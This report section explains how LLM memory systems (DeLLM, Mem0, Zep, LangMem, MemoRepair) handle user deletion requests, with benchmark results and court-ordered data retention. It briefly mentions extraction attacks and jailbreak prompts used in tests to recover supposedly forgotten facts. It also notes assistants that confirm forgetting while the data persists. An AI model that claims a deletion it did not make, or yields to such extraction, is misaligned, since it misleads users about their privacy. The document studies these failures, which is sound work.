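Ohrimenko's remedy is DeLLM, a program that sits between the user and the LLM. It consists of an LLM with no memory of its own, a database of past messages, and a provenance graph. DeLLM deletes a message's whole dependence set (defined at the start of this report) and is built to keep that set small.

When the user sends an ordinary message, DeLLM works as follows:

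1. It searches the database for the stored messages closest in meaning to the new one. It takes at most five, and only those with a cosine similarity above 0.25 (a score that compares two embeddings, with 1 for a perfect match).
2. It starts a new LLM session and sends only those messages and the user's new one.
3. It stores the user's message and the LLM's reply in the database.
4. It draws an arrow in the graph from every message that was in the context to the reply.

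When the user asks for a deletion, DeLLM searches the database for messages that match the request. It follows the arrows out from them until there are none left, then deletes every message it has reached. It doesn't store the request itself, because storing "Forget that I live in Paris" would put the fact back in the database.

Ohrimenko's worked example is a conversation of eight messages that alternate between the user and the LLM. In message 1, the user says they live in Paris.

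| Reply | Messages in its context | Goes if message 1 goes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 1, 3 | Yes |
| 6 | 5 | No |
| 8 | 1, 7 | Yes |

A search for "Paris" finds messages 1 and 2. It misses replies 4 and 8, though a reader could work out the city from them. The graph has arrows from message 1 to messages 2, 4 and 8, so deleting message 1 removes all four. Reply 6 stays because DeLLM included nothing about Paris in the LLM's input for that reply. The user's questions, messages 3, 5 and 7, also stay.

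### Why the latest messages cause trouble

An ordinary chatbot would have handled the conversation differently. It normally gives the LLM the most recent messages every time, whatever they are about. If each context contained just the previous exchange, the example would have this chain:

$$1 \to 2 \to 4 \to 6 \to 8$$

Each reply was in the context the LLM used to write the next one, so deleting message 1 would remove every later reply. In a conversation of 1,000 messages, that would be all 500 replies. Ohrimenko also counts the user's later messages as lost, though the formal definition covers only those the LLM wrote.

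Limiting how many messages the LLM sees doesn't help. In another of Ohrimenko's examples, the LLM sees only the last five messages. Message 1 has dropped out of the window by the time the LLM writes reply 8, but the reply still contains the user's location because the LLM picked it up from reply 4.

DeLLM avoids the chain by including a recent message only if the search selects it. This probably makes it worse at handling follow-up requests in everyday use. A request such as "make it shorter" isn't close in meaning to the paragraph it refers to, so the search could miss that paragraph. Ohrimenko's tests use questions that make sense on their own, so they don't measure this problem.

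### Looser rules

The strict rule can delete replies that didn't use the message, so Ohrimenko considers several ways to relax it. One is to delete only the replies that had the message directly in their context. Another is to follow the arrows for a fixed number of steps. The first would be enough for the Paris conversation as DeLLM handles it, because replies 2, 4 and 8 had message 1 directly in their context. But with the five-message window, it would leave reply 8, which contains the location.

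Another option is to estimate how much each message in the context influenced a reply, and keep the replies that the deleted message barely affected. This comes closer to what most users want, but it relies on an estimate instead of a record of what happened, and the estimate can be wrong about a reply that paraphrases the fact.

The simplest option, and the one I expect to work best in a product, is to show the user every message marked for deletion, and why it was marked, before deleting anything. The user can then keep the restaurant list and delete the rest. This also helps with vague requests, where the search may have matched the wrong message. But few people would read the whole list if a request covered hundreds of replies.

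These rules don't cover the user's own messages. Arrows in the graph lead only to replies, so a second message from the user, such as "I usually run next to river Seine", doesn't depend on the first. It survives unless the search matches it. DeLLM also stores each message whole, so if the user asks to delete an illness, a long message that also mentions a job and a move disappears entirely.

### How well it worked

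Ohrimenko tested DeLLM with two small OpenAI models, gpt-4.1-nano and gpt-5-nano, against two baselines. The first had no memory, so it served as a comparison with a system that never learned the fact. The second kept the whole conversation and was instructed to remove anything the user asked it to.

One test used 100 invented people, each described in ten statements. The user gave the system the statements, asked it to forget one, and then asked about that fact and three others. The other test used TOFU, a set of facts about fictitious authors, with 40 facts to forget and 400 to keep. A separate LLM judged whether each answer matched the correct answer. The figures are the percentages of questions about the facts to be forgotten that the system answered correctly, so after deletion a good system should score about the same as the system with no memory.

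| Test and model | No memory | Whole conversation, before and after | DeLLM, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people, gpt-4.1-nano | 1 | 100 → 96 | 100 → 2.5 |
| Invented people, gpt-5-nano | 1.7 | 100 → 98.5 | 100 → 2.5 |
| Authors, gpt-4.1-nano | 32.5 | 75 → 70 | 95 → 27.5 |
| Authors, gpt-5-nano | 35 | 89 → 95 | 92.5 → 37.5 |

The requests mostly had no effect on the system that was given the whole conversation. gpt-5-nano even answered questions about the author facts better after being asked to forget them. Ohrimenko suggests this happened because each request repeated the fact, placing it closer to the question.

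A model that had never seen the author facts still got about a third right by guessing (first column), which is why DeLLM's scores look high even after deletion. With gpt-5-nano, the gap between that model and DeLLM is 2.5 points, or one question out of 40. Ohrimenko also searched DeLLM's database and found nothing left that contained the answers.

Selecting five messages instead of sending everything had mixed effects on ordinary answers. On 100 long human conversations, DeLLM answered 79% of questions correctly with gpt-4.1-nano and 69% with gpt-5-nano, compared with 84% and 76% for the system that saw the whole conversation. On the author facts, DeLLM did better, with 89% against 68% using gpt-4.1-nano and 84% against 82% using gpt-5-nano.

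Deletion did no visible damage to the facts the user wanted to keep. DeLLM answered every question about the invented people's other facts, and its accuracy on the remaining authors rose by 6 to 9 points. I don't think we can learn much about collateral loss from this result, because the questions were about things the user had said, and the graph never leads to a user's message. Beyond the matching messages, DeLLM deletes only replies, and nobody tested whether the user would have missed those.

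A system told to forget in plain words is also a weak baseline. Semantic deletion is a stronger one. It removes every message whose similarity to the request exceeds a threshold, so a lower threshold removes more. On 20 of the invented people, a threshold of 0.2 cut correct answers about the deleted fact to 9%, but correct answers about the other facts fell from 100% to 86%. Semantic deletion needed a threshold of 0.1 to match DeLLM's deletion rate, and then only 25.8% of answers about the other facts were correct.

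The right threshold also varied with the data. At 0.4, the system still answered about half the questions on deleted facts about the invented people, but only 18% of those on deleted facts from the human conversations. That was close to the 13% that a model with no memory scored.

However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the graph, because the two systems also built their contexts differently. The system with semantic deletion was given the whole conversation when it answered, while DeLLM was given at most five messages. A version of DeLLM that deleted only the matching messages would have made a cleaner test. The requests also identified the exact message to delete, which real users rarely do.

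### The court order to keep deleted chats

DeLLM is designed to keep a deleted message out of the LLM's context. The company may still have copies of the message, and in 2025 a court prevented OpenAI from erasing its copies.

The New York Times and other plaintiffs suing OpenAI asked the court to make the company retain user content that might support their case. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI confirmed that it had been preserving deleted and temporary chats since mid-May. The court's order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as business customers who used OpenAI's API without a zero data retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) called the demand an overreach, and the company appealed.

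OpenAI's obligation to keep new chats indefinitely ended on 26 September 2025. In an update on 22 October, the company wrote that it would go on storing a limited set of user data from April to September 2025, which the Times was still demanding. Only a small legal and security team could access this data, and OpenAI had not handed it to the newspaper or the court. The company gave no date for deleting it. Conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom no longer fell under the requirement.

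OpenAI's current retention page again promises deletion within 30 days, with an exception for legal obligations. A future order could use the same exception.

### What a user can check from outside

The most useful check is to ask the assistant about the fact without stating it, for example, "Do I have any health conditions?" Asking "Do you remember my diabetes?" supplies the fact and may cause the assistant to save it again.

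ChatGPT's temporary chats are a good place to ask, because they don't create or update memories. The user can choose whether such a chat draws on existing memories. A careful test would use three of them:

- Before the deletion, ask with memories on. If ChatGPT doesn't know the fact, a wrong answer later proves nothing.
- After the deletion, ask the same question with memories on. OpenAI warns that changes can take time to spread, so it's worth repeating the test some days later.
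- Ask once more with the "Unpersonalized" setting, which shows what ChatGPT would answer without any memory of the user.

The user can also use the same chats to test for influence that a direct question would miss. They could ask for a week of dinner menus in each setting and see whether the personalised ones still avoid sugar. Answers vary from one run to the next, so they would need to compare more than one pair of menus.

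Users can also look for surviving copies by searching their chats, rereading the saved memories and opening the "Sources" list that sometimes appears under a ChatGPT answer. OpenAI cautions that the list may not show everything that shaped the response. Microsoft's *Manage your Copilot activity history in the privacy dashboard* explains how to download the history as a spreadsheet file, which is easy to search. That file is another copy of the fact, so the user should delete it afterwards.

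When a company runs Copilot for its staff, memories are kept in a hidden folder of each employee's mailbox. Administrators can search both the saved memories and the ones inferred from chats. But Microsoft doesn't write memory changes to the audit log, so an administrator can find that a memory is absent but can't show when it was removed or who removed it.

None of these checks can detect backups, internal logs, reviewers' copies or data under a legal hold. Someone in the United States who deleted a ChatGPT conversation in June 2025 could have run every check and found nothing, even though OpenAI still had the text.

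## Sending a forget request to a vector memory

Developers who build their own agents often use a ready-made memory library, and their users may have no settings page. So a user might type "forget that Norvik failed its audit" into the chat, and the software has to recognise this as a deletion request, then find and remove every entry it covers.

### How Mem0 stores a fact

Mem0 is a memory library that developers can run themselves or use as a hosted service. Its original design, described in *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), called an LLM twice for each exchange.

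First, the model read the newest pair of messages, the ten messages before them and a running summary of the conversation, and wrote out the facts worth keeping from the new pair. The software then embedded each fact and looked up the ten stored memories closest to it. In the second call, the model saw the fact beside those ten memories and chose one of four operations:

- ADD stores the fact as a new memory.
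- UPDATE adds detail to an existing memory.
- DELETE removes a memory that the fact contradicts.
- NOOP changes nothing.

"Closest" usually means the highest cosine similarity. For two embeddings $u$ and $v$, this is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

If each embedding had only two numbers, the cosine similarity of $u = (3, 4)$ and $v = (4, 3)$ would be $(12 + 12)/(5 \times 5) = 0.96$. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but the calculation is the same.

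A forget request may not trigger DELETE, because that operation is for memories that new information contradicts. "Norvik passed its audit" would give the model a reason to delete the stored claim that Norvik failed. "Forget that Norvik failed its audit" doesn't contradict that claim, so the model could easily treat it as another fact about the user and choose ADD, which would store another copy of the claim.

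In April 2026 Mem0 removed UPDATE and DELETE from this process. *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that overwriting and deleting sometimes destroyed useful information. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the new version keeps both cities, so the agent can still work out what "your old neighborhood" means. The documentation says "nothing is overwritten or deleted". Mem0 relies on its search to rank the current fact first.

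Mem0's new version, which keeps old facts, raised its score from 79.5 to 93.6 on questions about updated facts in LongMemEval, a test of chat memory. The new version also improved search, so the gain may not come from keeping old facts. On BEAM, a test with much longer histories, it scored only 35.7 on resolving contradictions at a length of a million tokens.

The new version also stores what the agent says and gives it the same weight as what the user says. If the agent replies "I've removed the note that Norvik failed its audit", that sentence could become a memory.

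Developers can still delete memories with a separate call. According to Mem0's *Remove Memories Safely*, they can delete one memory by its identifier, up to 1,000 in a batch, or everything that belongs to a given user or agent. A delete-all call that named no user used to wipe the whole project, but now produces an error. To delete a single belief, the developer first has to find the identifiers of all the entries that state it.

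### Why no threshold isolates the Norvik claim

You can find those entries with a similarity threshold, as in the semantic deletion that Ohrimenko tested. The scores below are invented, but they follow a common pattern in which embeddings capture what a sentence is about much more reliably than whether it is true.

| Stored entry | Similarity to "Norvik failed its safety audit" | Should it go? |
|---|---|---|
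| Norvik failed its safety audit. | 1.00 | Yes |
| Norvik passed its fire safety audit. | 0.90 | No |
| Norvik's audit came back as a fail. | 0.86 | Yes |
| Norvik's next safety audit is in October. | 0.79 | No |
| Do not order from Norvik. | 0.55 | Yes |
| Norvik sells gloves in boxes of 200. | 0.47 | No |
| March summary: late deliveries, a price rise and some trouble with Norvik. | 0.43 | Only the part about Norvik |

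A threshold of 0.95 deletes the first entry but leaves its near-duplicate. Lowering it to 0.85 deletes the near-duplicate, but also the true statement about the fire audit. The order ban is deleted only below 0.55, by which point the October date has been deleted too. At 0.40, the company loses everything it knows about Norvik, along with the record of the late deliveries and the price rise.

For a threshold to work, every entry to delete ($D$) would have to score higher than every entry to keep ($K$):

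$$\min_{d \in D} s(d) > \max_{k \in K} s(k).$$

Here the left side is 0.43 and the right side is 0.90.

Searching by name as well doesn't solve this. Mem0 now combines similarity with keyword matches and a boost for memories that mention the same person or company. The boost would raise the scores of both the order ban, which names Norvik, and the memory about glove boxes. Mem0 also warns that the same search produces different absolute scores in the new version, so a forget request that uses a threshold tuned on the old version may delete the wrong memories after an upgrade.

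The score works better for building a shortlist. The developer sets a low threshold, and a person or a model then decides on each entry.

### How Zep marks a fact as out of date

Zep, another memory service for agents, stores facts in a graph with three layers (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, *Zep*, 2025). The bottom layer keeps the original messages, which Zep calls episodes. In the middle layer, nodes represent people, companies and other entities, and each fact is a link, or edge, between two nodes. The top layer groups related entities and summarises each group.

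When a new fact arrives, Zep looks for duplicates only among the facts that connect the same two entities. This prevents it from merging a claim about Norvik with a similar one about Halvorsen. But it can miss near-duplicates when someone writes "Norvik" in one message and "Norvik Supplies" in another, because Zep may treat the two names as separate entities. Zep's *How Graph Creation Works* explains that the service prioritizes avoiding wrong merges, even if that leaves two nodes for one company.

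An LLM also compares the new fact with related older ones. If two facts contradict each other over the same period, Zep keeps the older one but records an end date for it. Each fact has four timestamps: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when Zep recorded it and when Zep marked it invalid. In an example from Zep's *Facts*, a user called Kendra loves Adidas shoes until a pair breaks, and then prefers Puma. Zep adds one fact about the broken shoes and another about the new preference, and tries to mark the fact that she loves Adidas as invalid.

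The old fact can still reach the agent, because Zep puts each fact's dates into the text it gives the model. This works for Kendra, whose taste did change, but less well for the Norvik mistake, because the claim was never true. If a correction arrives in April and Zep dates the new fact from then, the old entry will show Norvik's failed audit as valid from March to April. A model could reasonably conclude that Norvik failed the audit and later fixed the problem.

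Developers can also erase a fact from Zep by deleting its edge. According to Zep's *Deleting Data from the Graph*, deleting the original message removes the facts drawn from it only if no other message is linked to them, and the summaries of shared nodes may still contain the information.

Deleting a message doesn't undo its effects on other facts either. Suppose the graph said Norvik was an approved supplier, and the mistaken audit note led Zep to mark that fact as out of date. If the company deletes the note, the fact stays marked as out of date until someone restores it.

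### How BEMULA tests a forget request

In October 2026, Xie and colleagues published BEMULA, a benchmark for forget requests made in ordinary conversation. Its 50 dialogues between an invented user and an assistant range from about 100 turns to 3,500. In total, the users make 135 requests of six types.

| What the user wants removed | Requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | 32 | A medical check-up in December 2024 |
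| Several facts | 23 | A plan to study critical care nursing, and a cycling route |
| A whole category | 26 | All financial information |
| An inference | 13 | How long the user has lived at their address, which they never stated |
| A period of time | 20 | Everything from around June 2024 |
| An old value, in favour of a new one | 21 | A taste for Thai, Mexican and vegetarian restaurants, now replaced by Italian |

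The forget requests range from blunt commands to hints that avoid words like "delete". The scripted assistant always confirms that it has forgotten the information, without repeating it.

Each dialogue also has a control version in which small talk replaces the request. The memory system processes both versions from scratch and answers questions in a fresh session each time. When the user has asked it to forget the check-up, the system gets credit for not knowing the date only if it gave the right date in the control version.

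The 1,742 questions measure five things. Retention (224 questions) is whether the system knew the target facts in the control version. Efficacy (224) is whether, after the request, it stops giving those facts or, for a replacement, gives the new value. Preservation (150) is whether it still knows three unrelated facts per dialogue, and relearning (114) is whether it can store a new fact of the same kind afterwards. The other 1,030 questions are attacks that try to extract each target in five ways.

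In symbols, let $z_i$ be 1 if the answer to question $i$ is correct and $c_i$ be 1 if the system passed the matching control question. The system earns credit only for

$$\tilde{z}_i = z_i \wedge c_i,$$

which means that both have to be 1. Retention questions and questions about a new value have no matching control, so for those $c_i$ is always 1.

### Almost every request failed

Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems and a model that received the whole conversation. Each ran on GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and most also ran on the smaller Qwen3-32B. The table gives percentages for four of the systems, with the GPT-5.6-Luna result first and the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash result second. A-MEM keeps linked notes that it can rewrite, and LangMem extracts notes and can delete them.

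| System | Efficacy | Preservation | Attacks resisted | Requests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 8.5 / 17.0 | 80.0 / 86.7 | 4.7 / 12.6 | 0 / 0 |
| A-MEM | 33.0 / 29.5 | 59.3 / 54.0 | 24.7 / 21.2 | 0 / 0 |
| LangMem | 37.9 / 40.6 | 20.0 / 74.0 | 25.6 / 35.7 | 0 / 1.5 |
| Whole conversation | 26.8 / 53.6 | 73.3 / 46.0 | 27.6 / 32.9 | 0 / 0.7 |

No system on any model passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%). The standard is very strict, though. To pass a request about one fact, a system has to get 11 answers right, including those for all five attacks and all three unrelated facts. A system with an independent 80% chance of getting each answer right would pass only about 9% of such requests.

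The efficacy scores are more informative and also low. With GPT-5.6-Luna, Mem0 scored 8.5%, or 19 correct answers out of 224. The scores for replacement requests imply that at least 13 of those 19 answers gave a new value. So Mem0 got at most six right out of the 203 questions about facts it should simply have forgotten.

LangMem's preservation score of 20.0 on GPT-5.6-Luna overstates how much it wrongly deleted. It recalled only about half of the target facts in the control version, so it had probably failed to store many of the unrelated facts too. On DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it recalled 92% of the target facts and scored 74.0 on preservation.

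### What happened to the requests

The simplest system in the test stores every message as it arrives and cannot delete anything. It embedded the forget request and stored it like any other message.

Two others, LightMem and SimpleMem, couldn't act on the request in time. LightMem updates and merges its entries offline, outside the conversation. SimpleMem condenses each stretch of conversation into notes and never edits them, so a request can affect only the notes from its own stretch. A-MEM can't delete either, but a new message can cause it to rewrite related notes. That probably explains why it handled requests about one fact better than the other memory systems on GPT-5.6-Luna, with an efficacy of 46.2%. Mem0 scored zero on those requests.

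Xie and colleagues describe Mem0 as having an update step that determines whether to delete a memory, as in the 2025 design. If they ran a version from after April 2026, it did not have this step.

LangMem was the only system that could delete notes on request during the conversation, and the researchers had to switch that feature on. It considers only the notes its search returns for the current messages, so it misses any near-duplicates outside those results. Its efficacy on GPT-5.6-Luna fell from 66.7% in the shortest dialogues to 21.9% in the longest. It also deleted information nobody had asked it to delete, such as a user's street address.

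A model given the whole conversation has no separate memory to delete from, so it can only follow the instruction to forget. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash often applied that instruction too broadly. In 66 of its 81 failures on unrelated facts, it simply said it didn't have the information. In the same setup, GPT-5.6-Luna resisted only 9.7% of the attacks that told it to disregard earlier requests to forget.

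Indirect questions were enough to extract the fact from Mem0, without any such trick. On GPT-5.6-Luna, Mem0 resisted only 2.4% of these attacks.

### Replacing a value worked much better

With the two stronger models, every system scored at least 61.9% on replacement requests. For example, a user who said they now preferred Italian restaurants would usually get the answer "Italian" when they asked which kind they preferred. To give that answer, a system only has to store the new value and rank it above the old one, which most are built to do.

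The old value was still there, and under attack no system kept it hidden more than 30.5% of the time. Even a system that deleted the original entry may have stored the request, which names the Thai, Mexican and vegetarian restaurants the user wanted it to forget.

This may be enough for the Norvik mistake, as long as someone also removes the order ban, but it does little for a patient who wants an old diagnosis erased.

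### How far to trust the scores

GPT-5.6-Luna wrote the dialogues, and real users may phrase requests in ways that a single generator doesn't produce. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash graded the answers. Both models were also among those tested, which could have biased the comparison between them. A human annotator agreed with the grader on 98 of 100 sampled answers, so grading errors are unlikely to explain scores this low.

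The ranking of the systems is less certain. On DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, LangMem and the whole-conversation model were statistically tied on the overall score. The test also included only 13 requests about inferences and three dialogues of the longest kind. The main result doesn't depend on these details, because the upper limit for efficacy was at most 60.2% for every system when the dialogues were resampled.

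Xie and colleagues also deliberately left separate delete calls out of BEMULA, since most users can reach an agent only by talking to it. Mem0's score therefore measures how it handles a request made in chat, not what happens when a developer deletes a memory by its identifier.

### When the store receives an explicit command

*Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (Yang, 2026) tested explicit commands four months earlier, with a benchmark called ForgetEval. The test program bypasses the agent and sends commands directly to the store to replace a fact, stop returning it or delete it. It then runs a search and checks the ten best results for text that should or shouldn't be there, without using a model to judge them.

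ForgetEval has 1,000 simple cases built from templates and 385 harder ones. Mem0 passed 88.8% of the simple cases. Yang's reference system Lethe and the plain built-in store of the agent framework LangGraph each passed more than 99%. MemPalace, which keeps everything word for word and has no delete operation, passed none.

The harder cases show the threshold problem in real systems. In one category, the store has to delete one identifier, such as alice@x, and keep a similar one, alice.smith@x. In another, the identifier in the command differs from the stored entry, for instance in capitalization or spacing. In a third, the stored name is in a different script from the one in the command. The table gives the percentage of cases passed. Letta, another open-source agent memory, lacks an operation that 75 of the cases need, and its total counts those cases as failures.

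| Store | Similar identifiers | Different spelling | Different script | All 385 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethe (deletes by keyword) | 82 | 5 | 0 | 63.4 |
| Mem0, without LLM extraction | 31 | 47 | 55 | 68.3 |
| Mem0, with LLM extraction | 0 | 100 | 100 | 43.6 |
| Letta (searches by embedding) | 0 | 100 | 100 | 52.7 |
| Lethe, with an LLM at deletion | 79 | 92 | 100 | 91.7 |
| LangGraph, with an LLM at deletion | 79 | 100 | 100 | 93.2 |

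Keyword matching spares alice.smith@x but doesn't recognise a name in another alphabet. Letta's search by meaning has the opposite problem.

Yang credits the perfect scores of Mem0's extraction to the LLM, which standardizes different spellings when it stores them. But Letta got the same scores without an LLM at that stage. A simpler explanation is that both stores delete anything close to the target, which passes the spelling tests but fails the test with two similar identifiers.

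With extraction on, Mem0's pass rate on dated updates also fell from 100% to 8%, because Mem0 kept the old fact beside the new one instead of replacing it. Yang used DeepSeek-V3 for this test instead of Mem0's default model, but one would expect this result from a version that only adds facts.

The last two rows use the shortlist approach, in which an LLM decides which stored entries each command covers. This took about 2.3 seconds per case and cost about 17 cents for all 385 cases. Ordinary searches don't use the LLM. With an LLM, a store can also remove half of an entry. In the 40 cases where one sentence held two facts and only one had changed, the stores without an LLM failed every time, while the two with an LLM passed 78% and 85%. The March summary in the Norvik example needs this kind of edit.

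The gain depended heavily on the LLM. DeepSeek-V3 raised the totals by 28 to 30 percentage points and Qwen-2.5-72B by only about 13, while Llama-3.1-70B couldn't produce the required output format. All three models are now old. The gain was also smaller on 77 cases that outside contributors wrote, at 12 points for Lethe and 18 for LangGraph.

ForgetEval is much easier to pass than BEMULA. A store passes if the forbidden text is missing from ten search results, even if the store has only hidden the entry or kept the fact in other words. Exact text matching also treats some systems unfairly. Graphiti, the graph engine behind Zep, passed only 7% of the cases it could attempt, largely because it rewords facts, so the score is weak evidence of whether Zep can forget.

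The two benchmarks suggest that the stores are much better at deleting entries than at detecting a user's request to delete them. A developer could therefore intercept forget requests before the normal memory process, have an LLM pick the matching entries from a broad search, and delete those by identifier. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Yang tested this full sequence against attacks.

To remove the Norvik claim from Mem0, the company would search for Norvik, audits and supplier bans with a low similarity threshold, then delete the false fact, its near-duplicate and the order ban. It would also rewrite the March summary and add that Halvorsen failed. Mem0 advises repeating the search afterwards, but the second search can miss the same entries as the first. It's safer to list all the agent's memories and read the ones about suppliers, although even a complete list can't show whether the database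 has erased the old vectors from its files.

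## Repairing summaries and skills built on a deleted record

Deleting the mistaken audit claim doesn't delete the order ban and the March summary that the agent derived from it. The company can find these memories by following a record of which sources the agent used for each one, instead of searching for them. It can then decide whether to remove, rewrite or keep each memory.

### Codes that survived in summaries

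In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (June 2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured how often a deleted secret survives in a summary. They planted random codes, such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829, in chat histories from LongMemEval, with three codes in each history. A model could hardly guess such a code, so any answer containing one had to come from memory.

The memory had two tiers, the user's raw messages and the summaries that a model wrote from them. After each deletion, the researchers tried to extract the codes with a direct question, an indirect question and a jailbreak prompt, and noted which tier each code came from. The share of codes they could still recover from a tier is its forgetting residue score (FRS). The headline figure is the worse of the two:

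$$\mathrm{FRS}_{\text{worst}} = \max(\mathrm{FRS}_{\text{raw}},\ \mathrm{FRS}_{\text{summary}}).$$

If the raw tier scores 0 and the summaries score 0.21, the overall result is 0.21. Averaging the two scores would give 0.105 and make the deletion look twice as good.

The table compares the five deletion modes on Gemma 3 12B, with summaries that listed key personal facts.

| Mode | Raw messages | Summaries | Codes recovered |
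|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | Unchanged | Unchanged | 21% |
| Raw only | Code erased, old embeddings kept | Unchanged | 21% |
| Raw plus new summaries | Code erased, new embeddings | Rewritten from the cleaned messages | 0% |
| Full purge | Code erased, new embeddings | Code erased, new embeddings | 0% |
| Tombstone | Code replaced with a redaction marker | Code replaced with a redaction marker | 0% |

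GPT-4o-mini gave almost the same results, with 22% after raw-only deletion and zero after each of the last three modes.

After deleting only the raw text, the researchers could still recover 20% of the codes, no fewer than with no deletion, because the recoverable codes were in the summaries. Recovery was this low only because the summaries had already left out most of the codes. In a memory with no summaries, the researchers recovered 79% of the codes before deleting the raw text and none afterward.

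A diagnosis would probably survive summarising more often than a random code. In a separate test of facts worth remembering, summarising barely changed Gemma's recall of facts that can be paraphrased (44% before, 43% after). Recall of exact strings fell from 40% to 37%, and to 32% with one-sentence summaries. The deletion test couldn't measure this difference because it counted only exact codes. It also covered only 50 histories and didn't measure what someone could recover from the embeddings.

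Much more of a deleted record survives when a summary copies it in full. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) used summaries that joined the source messages word for word. After they deleted the original message, one direct question to Qwen2.5-7B recovered the secret in 68% of 200 cases. A matched agent that had never received the secret gave it in none. In 50 of the 64 cases where the question did not recover the secret, its parts were spread over separate records. Removing or rebuilding every summary that drew on the deleted message reduced recovery to zero.

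The same study shows that automated checks can miss leaks. Replies from Mistral and Phi-3 contained the secret in 77 and 78 of 104 cases, but the scoring program detected none of these leaks because it checked the wrong field for the answer.

### How MemoRepair withdraws and rebuilds memories

A developer can find a planted code in a summary with a text search. Finding the order ban takes a provenance graph, and some of what the graph finds will be worth rebuilding. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, describe a method for both jobs. It works on summaries, saved tool results and skills, which are procedures the agent has stored for reuse:

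1. **Trace.** Starting from the deleted or corrected item, MemoRepair follows the graph to everything the agent made from it, directly or through other items. It ignores links that only connect items on similar subjects.
2. **Withdraw.** It takes all of those items out of use before any repair starts.
3. **Plan the repairs.** It can recalculate a saved result, and a model can rewrite a summary or a written procedure from the records that remain. A skill held in trained weights needs an unlearning method. An item without enough remaining support stays withdrawn.
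4. **Choose.** It picks the repairs that are worth their cost.
5. **Validate and return.** It rebuilds the chosen items in order, so that each one uses the repaired versions of the items it depends on. Only those that pass their checks go back into use.

DeLLM, by contrast, deletes everything it traces and rebuilds nothing.

Withdrawing the affected items first means the agent has to work without them until they are repaired. When Zhao and colleagues skipped this step, repair took about half as long, but every affected item stayed in use until the repair finished. In the final checks, checking only the format of rebuilt items let through 88.6% of the bad ones and checking only their performance on test tasks let through 29.8%, while using both checks caught them all.

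Withdrawing an item only suppresses it, so a privacy request would also require erasing the text. One way to do that is to encrypt items along the provenance graph and destroy the keys.

### Choosing repairs by value and cost

Suppose the company corrects the Norvik claim, and four withdrawn items could be rebuilt. The numbers here are invented.

| Item | Value | Cost | Value minus cost | Has to be rebuilt first |
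|---|---|---|---|---|
| March summary | 2 | 3 | −1 | Nothing |
| Quarterly supplier report | 6 | 2 | +4 | March summary |
| Procedure for ordering gloves | 5 | 2 | +3 | Nothing |
| Old price comparison | 1 | 4 | −3 | Nothing |

The March summary isn't worth rebuilding on its own, but the quarterly report depends on it, and together they are worth 3. MemoRepair would therefore rebuild the summary, the report and the procedure, for a total of 6, and leave the price comparison withdrawn. If each item were judged separately, the summary would be rejected and the report lost with it, for a total of only 3.

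In symbols, let $x_i$ be 1 if MemoRepair rebuilds item $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. With value $w_i$ and cost $c_i$, it maximises

$$\sum_i (w_i - \lambda c_i)\,x_i,$$

subject to $x_i \le x_j$ whenever item $i$ needs item $j$. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily cost counts. It is 1 in the example, and Zhao and colleagues used 0.3. Four items allow only 16 combinations, but forty allow more than a trillion, so trying them all is impractical. MemoRepair instead converts the choice into a minimum-cut problem, a standard problem about networks that computers can solve exactly and quickly.

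### Results for deletion and correction

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on ToolBench, a set of tasks in which agents call software tools, and MemoryArena, which has longer tasks that depend on memory. They compared the method with six existing systems, including Mem0, Zep and A-MEM, and with exhaustive repair, which attempts every possible repair.

| Test and event | Affected items still in use: six existing systems | Affected items still in use: MemoRepair | Candidates repaired: MemoRepair / exhaustive | MemoRepair's cost (exhaustive = 1) |
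|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, deletion | 69.8–88.7% | 0% | 22.4% / 24.6% | 0.61 |
| ToolBench, correction | 76.5–88.9% | 0% | 45.1% / 48.8% | 0.57 |
| MemoryArena, deletion | 73.9–89.6% | 0% | 5.1% / 5.5% | 0.62 |
| MemoryArena, correction | 78.1–90.1% | 0% | 33.1% / 35.6% | 0.76 |

The paper's overall range for the existing systems is 69.8% to 94.3%, but the top figure comes from a third kind of event, in which a tool or its interface changes. None of the six systems has an operation for withdrawing derived items, so their scores reflect that missing feature more than poor implementation.

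MemoRepair made 91.1% to 94.3% of the repairs that exhaustive repair achieved. On ToolBench, it made 22.4 out of 24.6 (91.1%) after a deletion and 92.4% after a correction. The totals for exhaustive repair were themselves small. After a deletion on MemoryArena, it could restore only 5.5% of the candidates, because most of them needed the deleted record as an input. Much more can be rebuilt after a correction, which supplies a replacement for that record.

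Removing all the affected items without rebuilding them also leaves none in use, and requires no repair work. On ToolBench, deletion lowered the paper's 100-point task score by 1.96 points with plain removal and 1.60 with MemoRepair. Correction lowered it by 1.96 and 1.11 points, respectively. The score is calculated from the items that are missing or out of date, and doesn't measure how many tasks the agent completed. Still, these results suggest that plain removal is a reasonable response to a deletion request, while rebuilding is more useful after a correction.

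### What happens when links are missing

MemoRepair's result of zero depends on a complete provenance graph, which it had in the main experiments. It withdraws everything the graph reaches, and when Zhao and colleagues removed links at random, it quickly began to miss affected items.

| Links removed | Affected items still in use |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

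One missing link can hide everything beyond it. If a chain of $n$ links connects an item to the deleted record, and each link is missing with probability $p$, the item escapes with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $n = 19$, this gives 17.4% for $p = 0.01$ and 62.3% for $p = 0.05$, close to the measured figures. The fit is rough, but it shows why long chains of derived items need very accurate records.

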